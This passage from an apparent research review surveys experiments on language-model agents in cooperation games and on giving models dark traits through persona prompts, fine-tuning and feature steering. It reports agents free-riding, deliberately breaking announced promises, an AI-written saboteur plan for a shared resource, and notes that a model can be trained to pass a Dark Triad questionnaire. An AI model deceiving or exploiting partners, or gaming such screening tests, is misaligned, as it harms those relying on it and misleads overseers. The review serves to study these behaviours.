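The researchers tested one model from each of five developers. When six copies of the same model played together, four of the five models contributed about 20 units each at every positive risk level. People responded to the risk in the original version of this game, where groups met the target half the time at a risk of 90% and never at 10%.

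The first three columns of figures below show contributions at zero risk. The neutral prompt removes wording such as the statement that the group "must" reach the target. The third version adds to the neutral prompt that only the player's own cash payoff matters. In the last column, one copy of the model plays with five programs that always contribute 4, which is enough to reach the target without the model.

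| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, neutral prompt | No risk, selfish goal | Beside five large contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 32.9 |

Four models paid about as much when there was no risk of loss as when there was. Huynh and colleagues call this a default, a term that describes the behaviour without claiming what causes it. Generosity can't be the cause, because nobody benefits from the payments when there is no risk.

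In the last column, the large contributors reach the target anyway and get nothing from the model's payments, so those payments do not show models declining to exploit generous partners. Some models kept paying after the pool had reached 120 units, adding an average of 8.1 units for Qwen3-235B and 16.2 for Grok 4.20. Keeping the money would have been free-riding in the everyday sense, but it would not have made anyone worse off.

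Qwen3-235B hurt its partners in mixed groups. When equal shares from every player in the last round would have brought the pool exactly to its target, Qwen contributed nothing 92% of the time, compared with 0.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Groups of six Gemini models always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini models and one Qwen reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

This last-round defection also hurt Qwen. Suppose it has contributed 2 units in each of nine rounds and holds 22. At p = 0.9, contributing 2 more leaves it with 20 for certain if the others contribute too. Withholding them leaves it with 22 units and a 90% chance of losing everything, an expected 2.2, so a Machiavellian player would contribute. Qwen withheld its last contribution about as often when the group needed it as when it didn't, so it seems to have responded to the round number alone. That would fit a habit of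 last-round defection copied from games where it is profitable. Huynh and colleagues tested Qwen without a thinking mode, so this is another example of a model that free-rides without extended reasoning.

They also calculated which models would spread if agents copied more successful ones. Within a group, the player who contributes less always earns more, because all players face the same pool and risk. In a population of six agents, selection therefore favoured Qwen. At p = 0.9, groups in that population reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if each model were equally common. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups of six, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk.

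Having more agents helped cooperation in the experiment by Huynh and colleagues but hurt it in the simulation by Willis and colleagues. Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups that play together, which makes each contribution matter less. Huynh and colleagues kept the groups at six and enlarged the population they are drawn from, so beating one's own partners matters less than earning a lot in total. Extortion strategies fail in large populations for the same reason.

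### Objections to these games as tests

The studies differ in how well they distinguish behaviour that comes from an agent's instructions, from a disposition acquired in training, and from imitation of text.

| Study | Excludes | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Instructions as the reason models differ, since all received the same prompt | Disposition and imitation |
| Affonso | The same, and probably an order to maximize points as the cause of defection | Disposition and imitation |
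| Willis and colleagues | Instructions as the reason models differ when given the same attitude | Disposition and imitation, and how the models would play without an assigned attitude |
| Huynh and colleagues | Instructions as the sole cause of contributions at zero risk | A habit of equal sharing, whether from training or imitation |

A model that defects may only be following an instruction to maximize its points. This objection applies to the experiments by Payne and Alloui-Cros, and to the near-total defection that Tewolde and colleagues found in their baseline games. It applies less to Affonso's experiment, in which GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated, because Affonso describes a prompt with rules, history and a question but mentions no goal.

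Huynh and colleagues tested the effect of such an instruction directly. A selfish goal nearly eliminated Claude Haiku 4.5's and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's contributions at zero risk. At p = 0.9, though, these two models and GPT-5.6 Luna still contributed about 20 units each, which is also in a player's own interest if the others do the same. The goal therefore stopped pointless contributions without ending cooperation when the risk was high. The experiment used only one phrasing and only groups of identical models, so it can't show whether the same instruction would lead them to exploit a different partner. The results are still relevant to how agents would behave in use, because those acting for a customer will usually have a similar goal in their prompt.

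The models in the prisoner's dilemma experiments may also have been imitating game-theory texts. Affonso replaced the names of the moves with random letters but kept the familiar payoffs. The collective-risk game offers somewhat better evidence. Huynh and colleagues asked the models in separate calls which of two strategies would earn more on average. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, but their contributions stayed almost the same. They were evidently not reciting the correct theory when they played. They could still have been imitating people who split costs equally, and deleting the prompt's two hints at an equal split did not lower any model's contributions.

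Results can also depend on wording. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) links cooperation to the size of the payoffs and the language of the prompt. Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the threshold g/(1 + g) unchanged, so a player who maximizes expected points should not react to it. In the collective-risk game, two rewordings hardly changed the average contributions of four models, but one of the rewordings reduced Grok 4.20's average from 35.1 to 20.6 units. Most of the rates in these studies come from a single prompt, which makes them weaker evidence of a disposition than an average that stays similar across rewordings.

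Finally, models may not pursue their goal consistently enough for their moves to show what they would do for gain. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner had defected (22.2%) than after its partner had cooperated (14.3%), which neither kindness nor self-interest explains. Huynh and colleagues' models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the optimal choice was the equal share they tended to contribute anyway. Some of the errors may be arithmetic mistakes, because the prompt did not show the running total.

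This affects cooperative results more than exploitative ones. When Gemini 2.5 Flash switches to defection as matches get shorter, the switch is evidence that its play tracks its interests. A model that keeps cooperating might be giving weight to its partner, or it might have missed a chance to gain that a more capable successor might notice. Researchers could check by asking the model, in a separate call before the last round, which move would earn it more. If it answered correctly and still cooperated, that would be much better evidence of restraint, although Huynh and colleagues found that a model can also answer correctly and then follow a habit.

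## Experiments that give a language model dark traits

It is hard to tell why an unmodified model defects, so some researchers give a model a known trait and check how its behaviour changes. One method is a persona prompt, which describes a character for the model to play. Another is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a small set of examples and so changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. A third is feature steering, which strengthens chosen patterns of activity inside the model while it writes an answer, without changing its weights.

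Persona prompts have the largest effect but are the hardest to learn from. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) told Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that it was "a deeply Machiavellian person" who manipulates others for personal gain. Its average score on the 27-item Dark Triad questionnaire rose from 2.56 to 4.66 out of 5. But the model was following an instruction, so the result mainly measures how well it plays a part. Fine-tuning and steering can show more, because researchers can use them without telling the model how to behave in the test.

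### Fine-tuning on questionnaire answers

Lulla and colleagues trained models on the answers that a person with extremely dark traits would give to personality questionnaires. The Machiavellianism training set had 36 items. Each paired a statement with the most Machiavellian reply, such as strong agreement with "It is wise to flatter important people". Half of the replies agreed and half disagreed, so a model could not succeed by always agreeing. The narcissism set had 40 items and the psychopathy set had 64, although OpenAI's usage policies forced the researchers to drop 20 of the psychopathy items when training OpenAI's models. A fourth set combined all three.

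The researchers used seven models: the full and mini versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, and Llama 3.3 70B. Each also had four "light" versions, trained on the opposite answers, which made 56 fine-tuned models. The researchers tested the models on the same moral dilemmas and deception task they had given to people. The table shows averages across the seven models.

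| Training set | Endorses harm that serves no greater good | Endorses harm for a greater good | Lies that cost the receiver (of 3) | Honest messages that help the receiver (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 49.6% | 1.03 | 2.41 |
| Machiavellianism | 54.0% | 71.2% | 1.43 | 2.23 |
| Psychopathy | 50.2% | 70.6% | 1.53 | 2.02 |
| Narcissism | 40.3% | 67.5% | 1.62 | 1.81 |
| All three | 44.3% | 71.9% | 1.44 | 2.31 |

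Lulla and colleagues stress that the training items contained no instruction to deceive or to endorse harm. That is true, but the Machiavellian replies include strong disagreement with "There is no excuse for lying to someone else", so lying in a message task is not very surprising. The change in the moral dilemmas is more surprising, since few of the 36 items concern physical harm.

The result is harder to interpret because the researchers used a system prompt that described the model as trained to simulate personality profiles and included instructions to emulate the behaviour associated with specific traits. The paper's supplement does not make clear whether they used this prompt in training, testing or both. If they used it in testing, the fine-tuned models were partly playing a role, and the training had only determined which role they played.

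The training also failed to produce three distinct characters. Every dark version scored highest on Machiavellianism, including the versions trained on psychopathy, which averaged 3.96 on Machiavellianism and 3.58 on psychopathy. The narcissistic versions lied most often, and Lulla and colleagues see a parallel with their human participants. But the gap between them and the Machiavellian versions is 0.19 lies, about a quarter of the standard deviation across runs. A general antisocial tendency explains the results in the table about as well as three traits do, as it did in the large studies of people that used the Dark Factor.

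The fine-tuned models kept one feature of the human profile. The Machiavellian versions described themselves as much more inclined to enjoy other people's pain, while their cognitive empathy score was almost unchanged (3.62 before training and 3.63 after). Such an agent could in principle predict a partner's moves and be willing to harm it. Nobody has tested whether it would exploit a partner in a repeated game, and these models might play poorly anyway, because overfitting to the short answers in their training data had made them worse at following instructions in general.

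### Amplifying internal features

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Researchers label each feature by the kind of text that activates it, and can turn it up or down while the model runs.

To find features for dark traits, Berg and Lulla had Llama 3.3 70B respond to 140 questionnaire items twice, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one. They picked the three features most characteristic of the dark responses. These were labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". For comparison, they also searched the feature labels for words such as "Machiavellian" and "narcissistic" and found three other features.

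The behaviour score in the next table comes from 12 short scenes, which the model rated on a scale from 1 to 5. Higher scores are darker, except for cognitive empathy.

| Condition | Behaviour score | Dark Triad questionnaire | Cognitive empathy | Callousness | Endorses harm that serves no greater good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.38 | 2.56 | 3.92 | 1.77 | 20% |
| Three features amplified | 2.15 | 3.31 | 3.50 | 3.73 | 48% |
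| Same features turned down | 1.33 | 2.51 | 4.42 | 2.10 | 40% |
| Features found by label | 1.33 | 2.96 | 3.80 | 3.00 | 46% |
| Persona prompt | 4.83 | 4.66 | 4.27 | 5.00 | 40% |

Amplifying the three features raised the behaviour score by 0.77 points, about a fifth of the scale's range, while the persona prompt raised it by 3.45. With five features amplified at the same strength, the model gave usable answers to only 3 of the 12 scenes, which ruled out stronger steering.

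Four scenes account for about three quarters of the 0.77-point rise. In the two set at work, the steered model's ratings of its willingness to report a colleague's error for its own advantage and to claim credit for a team's work each rose from 2 to 4. It also rated itself more willing to let a misunderstanding in its favour persist and to retaliate for a public insult. These are ratings of hypothetical conduct, and the system prompt described the task as a personality questionnaire. A simulated workplace, where an agent deals with the same colleagues over many days and they can respond, would be a much better test of how the model behaves. The cognitive empathy score has the same weakness, since the model rated its own ability to read emotions without having to read any.

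Berg and Lulla report an effect size (Cohen's d) of 10.62 for the behaviour score. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual results. In a study of people, the spread comes from differences between people, and a value of 0.8 conventionally counts as large. Here the spread comes from five runs of one model on the same 12 questions. The runs were nearly identical, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.09, so even a modest difference between the averages produces a huge effect size. The same calculation gives 107 for the persona prompt. These figures show that the shift is repeatable, but not that it is large or that it would appear with other scenes or another model.

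The moral dilemmas are even less informative. Amplifying the features raised endorsement of pointless harm from 20% to 48%, but turning the same features down also raised it, to 40%. The increases may therefore reflect the disturbance to the model more than any trait. The dilemma results also conflict with the paper's claim that the features found by label changed only what the model reported about itself. Those features did not change the behaviour score, but they raised endorsement of harm about as much as the other three.

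Separately, the three features raised the behaviour score by 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32. Together, they raised it by slightly less than the sum of those effects, 0.85. The averages therefore don't support Berg and Lulla's conclusion that the features reinforce each other, which they based on the combined effect being larger than any single one. A few individual scenes changed only when all three features were active, so there may be some interaction that the averages don't show.

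### Are exploitation and deception separate?

The paper's most interesting claim is that steering made the model more exploitative without making it more deceptive. If exploitation and deception depended on separate internal mechanisms, a model trained to be honest could still take advantage of its partners, and a test for lying would not detect it.

In a deception task like the one Lulla and colleagues gave to people, the model recommended one of two options to a receiver who didn't know the payoffs. Its answers were the same in every condition, even under the Machiavellian persona prompt, which had pushed nearly every other measure towards the maximum. That alone suggests the task can't detect a change in honesty.

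Berg and Lulla's own checks also suggest that the model was neither lying for gain nor telling the truth at a cost. When they swapped the order of the two messages, the model changed its numerical answer, so it was reading the messages. But when they swapped the payoffs of the two options, it still recommended Option B, regardless of who benefited. In some scenarios, it explained that its choice was better for itself even though its payoff was the same either way.

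The other evidence is better, but it comes from only two of the 12 scenes. In one, the model could let a colleague take the blame, and in the other it could hide a car's defect from a buyer. Both the steered and unmodified models rated these scenes at 1, the lowest possible score. The ratings can change, since the persona prompt raised them. Its average over all 12 scenes was 4.83, and it could not have exceeded 4.33 if both ratings had stayed at 1. So the persona prompt made the model willing to deceive in these scenes, but steering did not.

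Steering was also a much weaker intervention. It moved some ratings from 2 to 4, but may have been too weak to change answers that are harder to shift, even if the same mechanism produces both. The division between exploitation and deception is doubtful too. The test counts letting a useful misunderstanding persist as exploitation and concealing a car's defect as deception, though in both cases someone profits by staying silent. In the moral dilemmas, the steered model became willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner, which is plainly deceptive.

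Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training has protected honesty more thoroughly than other virtues. This may be true for some kinds of lies, but Lulla and colleagues found more lying after fine-tuning in the same type of task, on average across seven models that included Llama 3.3 70B. The separation between honesty and other virtues remains a hypothesis based on two test questions until someone repeats the steering experiment with a deception task that is sensitive to payoffs.

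### Bargaining with a dark persona

Ferraz and colleagues tested whether an assigned trait changes play in the ultimatum game. They gave 17 open models, with 1 to 20 billion parameters, one of five character descriptions based on the Dark Factor, ranging from level 1 to level 5. The level 1 character rarely harms others and puts fairness before personal gain, while the level 5 character ruthlessly pursues its own interests. Proposers either split €40 equally or kept €32 and offered €8. Responders accepted or rejected an offer of €8.

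Fair offers fell steadily from 91% at level 1 to 17% at level 5. Among people grouped by their Dark Factor scores, they fell from 90% to 34%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, which the researchers tested in a smaller sample, always made the fair offer at levels 1 and 2 and never did at levels 3 to 5.

The unfair offer was also more profitable than an equal split. The responding models accepted it about 80% of the time, so it was worth an expected 0.8 × €32 = €25.60, while an equal split was worth at most €20. The experiment shows that a model can act on a description of selfishness. It cannot show which of the two strategies the model has adopted, because a psychopathy-like agent and a Machiavellian agent would both have made the unfair offer.

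Responders hardly followed their descriptions. Acceptance rose from 69% at level 1 to 92% at level 3, then fell to 75% at level 5. The fall is odd because a player who wants only money should accept €8 every time. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that safety training may resist the most selfish descriptions. Another explanation is the wording of the level 5 description, whose character may also enjoy other people's suffering. Rejecting the offer costs the responder €8 and the proposer €32, which a spiteful character might want. People with high Dark Factor scores rejected far more offers than people with low scores.

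The models' stated reasons changed much more smoothly than their choices. Between levels 1 and 5, the share of justifications that mentioned fairness dropped from 89% to 9%, and the trend appeared in both roles. Responders thus sounded more selfish while their decisions moved up and down. This is a reason for caution about Payne and Alloui-Cros's view that their models' rationales drove the models' moves, since a persona can change the explanation and leave the decision largely as it was.

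### Personas in repeated play

A repeated game can show how a persona responds to retaliation, which a single offer cannot. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players cooperate by splitting and defect by stealing. The players exchanged messages in European Portuguese before choosing. Four small open models played 20 characters, including a car salesman who always thinks of his own profit and a teacher who keeps her word. Their partner was GPT-4.1 mini, which had no assigned character or strategy.

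Both players split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. The characters had some influence. Those that the researchers classed as self-interested or analytical exploited their partner most often, though the analytical group had only two members. The underlying model also mattered. Microsoft's phi4 and Mistral's Ministral split in every round of most sessions, while Google's two Gemma models varied their play much more.

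Leon and colleagues based their groups on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits, so they did not design any of the characters to be psychopathic or Machiavellian in the technical sense. A bigger problem is that the partner had no fixed strategy. A selfish character might have split because it expected retaliation, because its model splits by default, or because a friendly conversation had come first. Testing the same 20 characters against a partner that always splits and another that plays tit-for-tat would help to separate these explanations.

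Personas had a much stronger effect on proposers in the ultimatum game than on players here. The prompts probably explain part of the difference. Ferraz and colleagues told each model how much it valued its own payoff over other people's, which nearly determines the offer. A model given a life story has to work out what the character would do in a game for points, and a small model may fall back on its usual play. In support of this, when Ferraz and colleagues rewrote the prompts to tell selfish responders that €8 was better than nothing, acceptance began to rise with selfishness in the five models they tested.

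Dark traits did not hurt agents' performance in text adventure games. In *Persona Dynamics*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A separate classifier assessed whether each possible action fitted a trait, and the agent received a bonus for choosing actions that did. Over 15 games, agents steered towards psychopathy averaged 6.0 points and those steered towards Machiavellianism 5.9, compared with 5.6 for agents with no trait. Agents steered towards openness, a trait associated with curiosity, did best with 6.5. The difference for Machiavellianism could easily be chance, and the one for psychopathy is weak evidence of a benefit because the researchers compared eight traits. Agents score by exploring and solving puzzles, and the games contain no other player who earns points, so the results provide little evidence about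 exploiting a partner.

### One uncooperative agent in a group

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, asked how much harm one uncooperative agent does to a group that shares a resource. They began with a taxonomy of six kinds of behaviour, drawn mainly from game theory:

| Behaviour | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Greedy exploitation | Takes more than its share, often behind polite language |
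| Strategic deception | Makes cooperative promises while planning to defect |
| Threat | Demands concessions by threatening to do damage |
| Punishment | Harms rule-breakers or rivals, even at a cost to itself |
| First-mover advantage | Takes its share early and leaves others with worse options |
| Panic buying | Overuses the resource because it fears that others will |

Greedy exploitation resembles the psychopathy-like strategy, and strategic deception resembles the Machiavellian one. Punishment and panic buying, however, can come from an agent that would rather cooperate but is retaliating or expects the worst of others. A detector that treats all six alike would therefore also flag agents that are defending themselves.

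Four agents then played in GovSim for up to 12 rounds, and one of them followed a script. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five plans for each behaviour, discarded the invalid ones, scored the rest on criteria that included profit and persuasiveness, and revised the best plan after every round. Human annotators recognized the intended behaviour in 29 of 30 runs. The table shows how many rounds the resource lasted, and its last column gives the average over the six behaviours.

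| Model | All four cooperate | One uncooperative agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The paper's abstract states that cooperative agents kept the system perfectly stable, but this was true only of the two GPT models. Mistral 7B used up the resource in the first round even with no saboteur present, so the weaker models were already seriously bad at managing a shared resource. The saboteur's effect is easier to isolate in the GPT models, where a single saboteur cut the life of the resource by half or more.

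The type of behaviour also affected how long the resource lasted. Greedy and first-mover agents destroyed it fastest, while deceptive agents took longer. Groups with a punishing agent lasted longest, because that agent acts only after another has taken too much. But its limit could be too strict. One sample plan tolerated at most 8 units per agent per round, although agents in fully cooperative GPT groups averaged 10 without exhausting the resource. A punisher following that plan would attack partners who were doing no harm.

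Whether greed earns more than cooperation depends on the length of the game. In one sample plan, a greedy agent takes 25 units in each of the first five rounds and whatever is left in the next two, for a forecast total of 145. Full cooperation earned each GPT agent 120 units over 12 rounds, or 10 a round. At that rate, cooperation would overtake the greedy plan in the fifteenth round, so a Machiavellian agent expecting a much longer game would have reason to avoid depleting the resource.

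The uncooperative agent was acting out a plan, so these results show how fragile the group is, not how likely a model is to behave this way. Careful planning contributed a lot to the damage. With a single unchecked plan, the group scored about 51 out of 100 on the researchers' overall measure of stability, compared with 16 under the full procedure. In the version published in 2026, Kulshreshtha and colleagues add that defences using language models detected some of the behaviours but largely missed others.

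### Faking good on a questionnaire

Giving an agent a questionnaire before deployment would be the simplest way to look for dark traits, but the answers could be misleading. Psychologists worry about people "faking good", or answering so as to look better than they are, and a model's answers can mislead even without that intention. Popa and colleagues found that most of the models they tested gave less dark answers when the prompt described a job assessment, although the models themselves had not changed.

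Training can also lower a model's score on a Dark Triad questionnaire. Lulla and colleagues trained "light" versions of models on at most about 140 answers to other questionnaires. These versions scored 1.89, compared with 2.73 for the unmodified models. A developer could therefore deliberately make a model pass with little training data, and might do so by accident if the training data included similar items.

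In the steering experiment, questionnaire scores did not always match behaviour. When Berg and Lulla turned their three features down, the model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy fell, but its endorsement of pointless harm doubled. Steering the features found by label gave the model a darker self-description but did not change its responses in the 12 scenes. Questionnaire scores may still be useful as a quick check on whether a persona prompt or a round of fine-tuning has taken effect, but they need checking against the agent's moves when the aim is to predict how it will treat a partner that trusts it.

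### What an induced trait reveals about an unmodified model

Lulla and colleagues argue that 36 items are too few to teach a model a new character, so the training must have activated an existing structure. They speculate that safety training suppresses psychopathic personas without removing them, because psychopathy was the trait on which models scored lowest before the dark training and changed most after it.

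The first part of the argument is persuasive, since a model's vast training data certainly includes writing about manipulative people, and the model can produce text in their manner. But training toward light traits worked too, and by the same reasoning every model also contains a hidden virtuous character. The results show that training can move a model in either direction, but not how the model would behave without that training. A simpler explanation for the large change in psychopathy is that its score started lowest and so had the most room to rise.

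How easily a prompt can change a model's behavior still matters, because companies and users will write their own prompts. An operator who asks an agent to negotiate ruthlessly is giving it a mild persona, and the ultimatum game results suggest that its offers will change accordingly. This is a risk even if the unmodified model has no exploitative tendency.

Berg and Lulla amplified features and recorded the answers. Researchers could learn more about unmodified models by measuring features instead. They could have an unmodified model play a prisoner's dilemma and check whether the "manipulation and control" feature becomes active just before the model defects on a cooperating partner, but not when it retaliates. This pattern would connect the feature to exploitation that nobody had asked for.

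In the existing persona experiments, models that received the same descriptions behaved differently. In the data from Ferraz and colleagues, the level of the Dark Factor accounted for 37% of the variation in offers, and the choice of model for another 23%. For responders' decisions, the level accounted for only 4% of the variation and the choice of model for 42%. Some models accepted every offer, while one accepted fewer than 20%. The persona can't explain this difference because it was the same for all of them, though some of the variation between models may reflect how well small models understand the game.

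## Experiments with promises, negotiations and contracts

If agents can talk before they act, a Machiavellian agent can promise to cooperate, let its partner rely on the promise, and then defect. In most of the games described so far, agents couldn't make promises, so the results don't show whether they would keep them.

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for non-binding statements that don't directly affect anyone's payoff. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player wants its partner to cooperate whether or not it plans to cooperate itself, so its promise to cooperate carries no information about what it will do. A promise can still matter if the partner believes it, or if the same players meet again and can punish a lie.

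### Plans, announcements and actions

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent first wrote a private plan containing its intended action, its announcement and how it would react to the others. The agents then took turns announcing an action, each seeing the earlier announcements. After seeing all the announcements, each agent chose what to do. The agents then learned what everyone had done and earned, and gave each other trust scores from 1 to 5, which appeared in their next planning prompt. They were told to seek the highest possible payoff but not how many rounds there would be.

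The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in groups where every agent used the same model. The figure in brackets is the share of those breaches that the agent had already described in its private plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma (a shared restaurant bill) | 96.7% (100%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar (fun only if under half attend) | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
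| Shared fishing lake | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma (one must pay or all lose) | 29.2% (4%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| Public goods | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Weakest Link (the lowest effort sets the reward) | 15.3% (76%) | 0% | 25.0% (75%) |

The rate of broken promises varied more by game than by model. Averaged over the three models, it ranged from 13% in Weakest Link to 74% in the diner's dilemma, while the models' averages over the six games ranged from 33% for Claude to 64% for Llama. The models' ranking also changed between games. Of the three models, Llama broke its word least often in the fishing-lake game and most often in the bar game, so none of these rates measures a general tendency to lie.

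Claude's perfect record in Weakest Link is weak evidence of its honesty, because players gain nothing by lying there. Each player earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own effort. If the other four choose the maximum effort of 5, the fifth player earns 5 by matching them and 4 by dropping to 4. Anyone who announces 5 and is believed therefore has a selfish reason to keep the promise.

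In the games where GPT and Llama broke nearly all their announcements, they had almost always planned to. But when GPT broke an announcement in the volunteer's dilemma, it had usually planned the action it announced, then switched after the other players made their announcements.

### Broken promises that exploit nobody

The diner's dilemma shows that a broken announcement is not necessarily exploitation. Five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the diner who eats it and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. A diner who switches from the cheap dish to the expensive one gains $5 of enjoyment and pays $6/5 = $1.20 more, for a net gain of $3.80. Each of the other four also pays $1.20 more. Everyone nets $3 if all order the cheap dish and $2 if all order the expensive one.

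GPT and Llama agents broke their announcements about equally often in this game, but in opposite directions. The GPT agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one, and each earned exactly $2.00 a round. The Llama agents' lies were just as premeditated, but they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so they cooperated almost perfectly and averaged $2.99 a round.

Llama's high rate of broken announcements in the bar game was also harmless. Its agents averaged almost exactly the payoff for staying at home, so they must have repeatedly announced that they would go and then stayed home. The measure has a further problem in the three games with numerical choices, where any difference between announcement and action counts as a breach, even when an agent announces a contribution of 3 tokens and gives 5.

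Breaking promises could also backfire. In the first round at the fishing lake, Claude agents broke 95% of their announcements. Together, the five agents caught more than the lake could sustain in every trial, and none earned anything.

### Deception early rather than late

Shi and colleagues mostly found the reverse of what a Machiavellian player should do, which is keep its word while trust is useful and break it when the gain is largest. In the diner's dilemma, every Claude agent went against its announcement in the first round, but only 6% did in the second, and the rate stayed below 30% after that. Their payoff stayed at about $2, so they were still ordering the expensive dish instead of cooperating, but had mostly stopped promising to cooperate.

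In the public goods game, Claude and GPT agents both became more honest but contributed different amounts. By the last round, both broke fewer than 10% of their announcements, down from 97% or more at the start. The average payoff in this game is 5 plus half the average contribution, so Claude's average of 6.07 implies that its agents gave about 2.1 of their 5 tokens. GPT's average of 5.03 implies that its agents gave almost nothing, so they were free-riding while mostly doing what they announced.

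The trust scores have the same limitation. When one Claude agent played the diner's dilemma with four GPT agents, about 90% of both models' first announcements were false. By the fourth round, all the agents truthfully announced that they would order the expensive dish. Trust rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 even though no agent had ever cooperated, because the agents were rating how predictable their partners were.

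Only GPT in the volunteer's dilemma became more deceptive over time, with breaches rising from 10% to more than 30%. Shi and colleagues suggest that it learned to leave volunteering to others who had shown they would do it. That would be closer to a Machiavellian strategy, although GPT rarely mentioned this in its private plans.

### Who gains when models are mixed

Shi and colleagues also put one agent running one model in a group with four agents running another. These are the average payoffs per round in the diner's dilemma.

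| Single agent and group | Single agent, announcing first | Group | Single agent, announcing last | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama among GPTs | 0.82 | 2.37 | 0.23 | 2.68 |
| Llama among Claudes | 0.02 | 2.62 | −0.10 | 2.67 |
| GPT among Llamas | 4.15 | 2.60 | 6.31 | 1.82 |
| Claude among Llamas | 5.99 | 1.95 | 5.54 | 1.98 |
| Claude among GPTs | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

One exploiter among four steady cooperators would earn 6.80 and leave them 1.80 each. GPT came close to that result when it announced last. A lone Llama instead earned less than its partners. If its four partners always order expensive, ordering cheap lowers Llama's payoff by 3.80 and raises each of theirs by 1.20. The payoffs when Llama announced first are consistent with it ordering cheap in about 31% of rounds among GPTs and 52% among Claudes.

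The researchers attribute the gaps to how the models treat an announcement. Llama seems to take it as a commitment and adjusts its order to match, while GPT and Claude take it as cheap talk. The evidence for this is mixed. A lone Llama's orders matched the GPTs' announcements more often than the GPTs' orders matched Llama's (52% versus 43% when it announced first), but among Claudes, Llama's orders matched less often than theirs did (55% versus 80%). A match can also be a coincidence, since a Claude that always orders expensive will match any Llama that announces expensive. Llama may simply be more inclined to order cheap, whatever the others announce.

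A payoff gap doesn't prove exploitation either. In the bar game, one Claude playing with four Llamas and announcing first earned 7.40 a round, while the Llamas earned almost nothing. They earned so little because they stayed at home, and Claude's going to the bar didn't reduce their payoffs.

### Bargaining over a supply contract

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContractSim, a test in which a customer and a caterer negotiate a contract in ordinary language, covering prices, deliveries and payments, then carry it out over 11 weeks. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol played both roles. Only the caterer knows how likely ingredients are to become more expensive, spoil or fail to arrive, so it has both the opportunity and a motive to mislead the customer.

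Hard bargaining can be described mathematically. For comparison with the models, the researchers programmed a negotiator that starts with an ambitious target and lowers it as the deadline T approaches:

target(t) = minimum + (opening target − minimum) × (1 − (t/T)^(1/β)).

The minimum is what the negotiator would get without a deal, and β sets how fast it concedes. It concedes at a steady rate with β = 1, but with β = 0.2 it has given up only 3% of the range by the halfway point, which makes it a very hard bargainer.

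The language models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15.1% of the contracts did not benefit both sides. The problem was worst under high uncertainty. In one such setting, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average, although the simple program could find such contracts without either side revealing its private information. Models in both roles also often passed over a good offer and later accepted a worse one.

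These results look more like poor judgement than ruthlessness. Between 11% and 31% of the caterers' proposals, depending on the model, were infeasible. A caterer might make such a proposal to win the deal or because it has miscalculated, and ContractSim can't distinguish the two because it doesn't count false statements. Bargaining behaviour may also be only weakly related to cooperation in other settings, as Affonso's bargaining games suggested.

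### Carrying out a contract that nobody enforces

The customer pays in odd weeks and the caterer delivers in even weeks, so the first payment comes before any food and the last one after all of it. Nobody enforces the contract, unlike the binding payment contracts that a later section covers. Sajja and colleagues define three rational strategies for this stage:

- The complier earns as much as it can while keeping the contract, whatever the other side does. It corresponds to an unconditional cooperator.
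- The exploiter makes the most profitable response to a complier. In practice it pays nothing, or delivers nothing, from the start.
- The conditional complier keeps the contract until it sees a violation, then stops for good, like a grim trigger player.

The table shows what compliers and exploiters earn in dollars. The customer's figures include its $200 budget, which it keeps if there is no deal.

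| Strategy | Partner is a complier | Partner is a conditional complier |
|---|---|---|
| Complying customer | 343.0 | 343.0 |
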